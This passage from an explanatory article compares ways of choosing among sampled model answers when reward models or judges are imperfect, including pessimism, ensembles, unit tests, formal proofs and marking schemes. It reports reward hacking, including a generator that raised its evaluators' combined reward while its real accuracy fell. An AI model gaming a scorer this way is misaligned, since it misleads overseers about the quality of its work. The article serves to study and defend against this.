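| Selection by | School mathematics | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
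| Reward score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward score and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

Ignoring the reward score worked best on two of the three tests, so much of the gain may have come from choosing typical answers, as voting does, rather than from correcting a useful score. A penalty for being unusual also counts against a correct answer reached in an original way.

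Pessimism cannot correct an earlier filter's errors. When Wachi and colleagues applied pessimism after their safety filter, it limited the rise in unsafe answers with the Beaver reward model. With the Skywork model, which ranked safe answers higher, pessimism produced more unsafe answers than ordinary selection did (8.7% compared with 6.8%, with 256 candidates).

### Using several reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose three models give one answer 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 7 and 6. The first answer has the higher average, but the second wins if you compare their lowest scores. Using the lowest score protects against an answer that two of the models overrate, but not one that all three overrate.

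How much an average helps depends on how similar the models' errors are. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

models with independent errors. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under 2. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also show why disagreement between the models cannot reveal a shared error. If all of them give a faulty proof 7 out of 7, their scores look exactly as they would for a perfect proof.

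Finding errors that all the models in an ensemble share requires an outside measure of quality. One stronger judge isn't enough, because if it underrates an answer, every model in the ensemble will appear to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab recommend two reference measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

Real ensembles do share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles beat single reward models in both training and selection. Ensembles worked better when their models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking remained because all the models made similar mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem when a generator trains against several evaluators. Late in training, the evaluators' combined reward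 kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell. Training puts more pressure on a scorer than selection does, so this result doesn't show how soon selection with an ensemble would fail.

### Checks that don't rely on an impression

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so persuasive comments or tidy code cannot help a wrong program pass. But if a bug affects 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will all miss it about 37% of the time. A developer can also run the candidates on new inputs and compare their outputs. Any disagreement means at least one candidate is wrong, but candidates that agree may share a bug.

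A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Barring a bug in the checker, a faulty proof cannot pass, however many are sampled. But the checker only confirms the formal statement, which may not match the original question. If someone formalised the circle problem and treated rotations as the same arrangement, a valid proof would give 8 instead of 56. Many questions, such as which of two essays is clearer, have no formal version.

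A marking scheme breaks a judge's overall impression into separate decisions, but the judge can still get any of them wrong. ProofGrader's scheme brought o3's marks closer to the experts', though schemes did not improve selection in the later rerun with other models. A judge following a scheme can also give too few marks to a valid solution that takes an unexpected route, or miss a false claim that no item covers.

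Adding an imperfect check to a judge can make selection much more reliable if the two make errors independently. In the earlier example, 1% of all proofs were correct, and only 6% of those the judge accepted were correct. Adding a check that passes every correct proof and 10% of wrong ones raises that 6% to 39%.

### Matching the method to the failure

| Method | Failure it addresses | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
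|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing n on held-out questions | Quality falls as n grows | True quality for a sample of answers | The best n differs between questions |
| Soft best-of-n | A small scoring error decides the winner | A value for λ | Extreme raw scores still win |
| Best-of-Poisson | Soft selection needs a large pool | A value for μ | Quality falls if μ is too high |
| HedgeTune | The setting is too aggressive or too cautious | Paired proxy and true scores | Quality may have several peaks |
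| Majority of the Bests | One overrated candidate wins | Final answers that a program can compare | A wrong answer may win most draws |
| Best-of-Majority | The scorer overrates a rare answer | Comparable final answers and a value for α | The filter may remove a rare right answer |
| Pessimistic selection | Large n exposes more scoring errors | A value for β | It may lose some of a good scorer's benefit |
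| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | The scorer misjudges answers unlike its training data | Typical answers and access to the reward model's internal states | Original right answers lose points |
| Ensemble of reward models | One model makes an error the others don't | Models with different errors | All the models may share an error |
| Unit tests | A faulty program looks right | Inputs with known outputs | Untested inputs may trigger bugs |
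| Formal proof | A faulty argument looks right | A formal version of the question | The formal version may be wrong |
| Marking scheme | The judge's overall impression is unreliable | A list of what earns points | The judge may misapply the list, or the list may be incomplete |
| Swapping or shuffling the order | A candidate wins because of its position | Repeated calls or random orders | Errors unrelated to position remain |
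| Knockout, then repeated marking | The judge misses an error on one reading | Many judge calls | The judge may miss the error every time |
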